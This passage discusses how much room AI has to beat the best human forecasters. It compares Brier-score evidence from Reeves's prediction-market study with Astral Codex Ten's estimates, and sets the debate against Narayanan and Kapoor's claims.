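*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. For forecasting, the evidence supports at most "soon to be". AI has caught up with the best individual forecasters, but we would expect that too if they were already near the limit.

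### How much room the best forecasters leave

Daniel Reeves, a computer scientist, thinks forecasting has little room to improve. In a 2010 study, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on American football games and 6 per cent on cinema takings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sport is a poor guide, because leagues match teams evenly to keep the results uncertain.

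The reply compares Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In Reeves's football data, the markets improved on that by about 0.04. On Metaculus questions, most of them about geopolitics, the professionals improved on it by 0.13. So the professionals have already removed about three times as much uncertainty from those questions as the markets removed from football.

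Astral Codex Ten then estimates how well the best possible AI might do, using a scale on which an average person scores about 0, a professional about 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. The estimates assume that AI's final lead over people will resemble some earlier advance:

| Earlier advance | Best possible score | Average forecast for an event that happens, when the market says 50% |
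|---|---|---|
| From simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From ordinary superforecasters to the best team | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess players to chess programs | 85 | 62% |

All three comparisons are guesses, and the essay presents them as such. The percentages also make the gains look smaller than they are. Suppose a market gives 50 per cent on 100 questions, and a well-calibrated AI gives 64 per cent on half of them and 36 per cent on the rest. The AI's average forecast for the events that happen is only 54 per cent, but it has separated questions the market rated equally likely into two clearly different groups.

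An advantage of that size can also compound with repetition. A gambler who wins 64 per cent of even-money bets, and stakes 28 per cent of their money each time, would typically multiply it about 50-fold in 100 bets. But in real markets, prices would soon move against such a gambler, and an official who must decide whether to prepare for a war can't repeat the bet.

In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves argues that forecasting is the exception in leaving little room for improvement, and that AI will eventually far exceed people at most other things. If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor could be correct about forecasting but wrong about how many tasks resemble chess.
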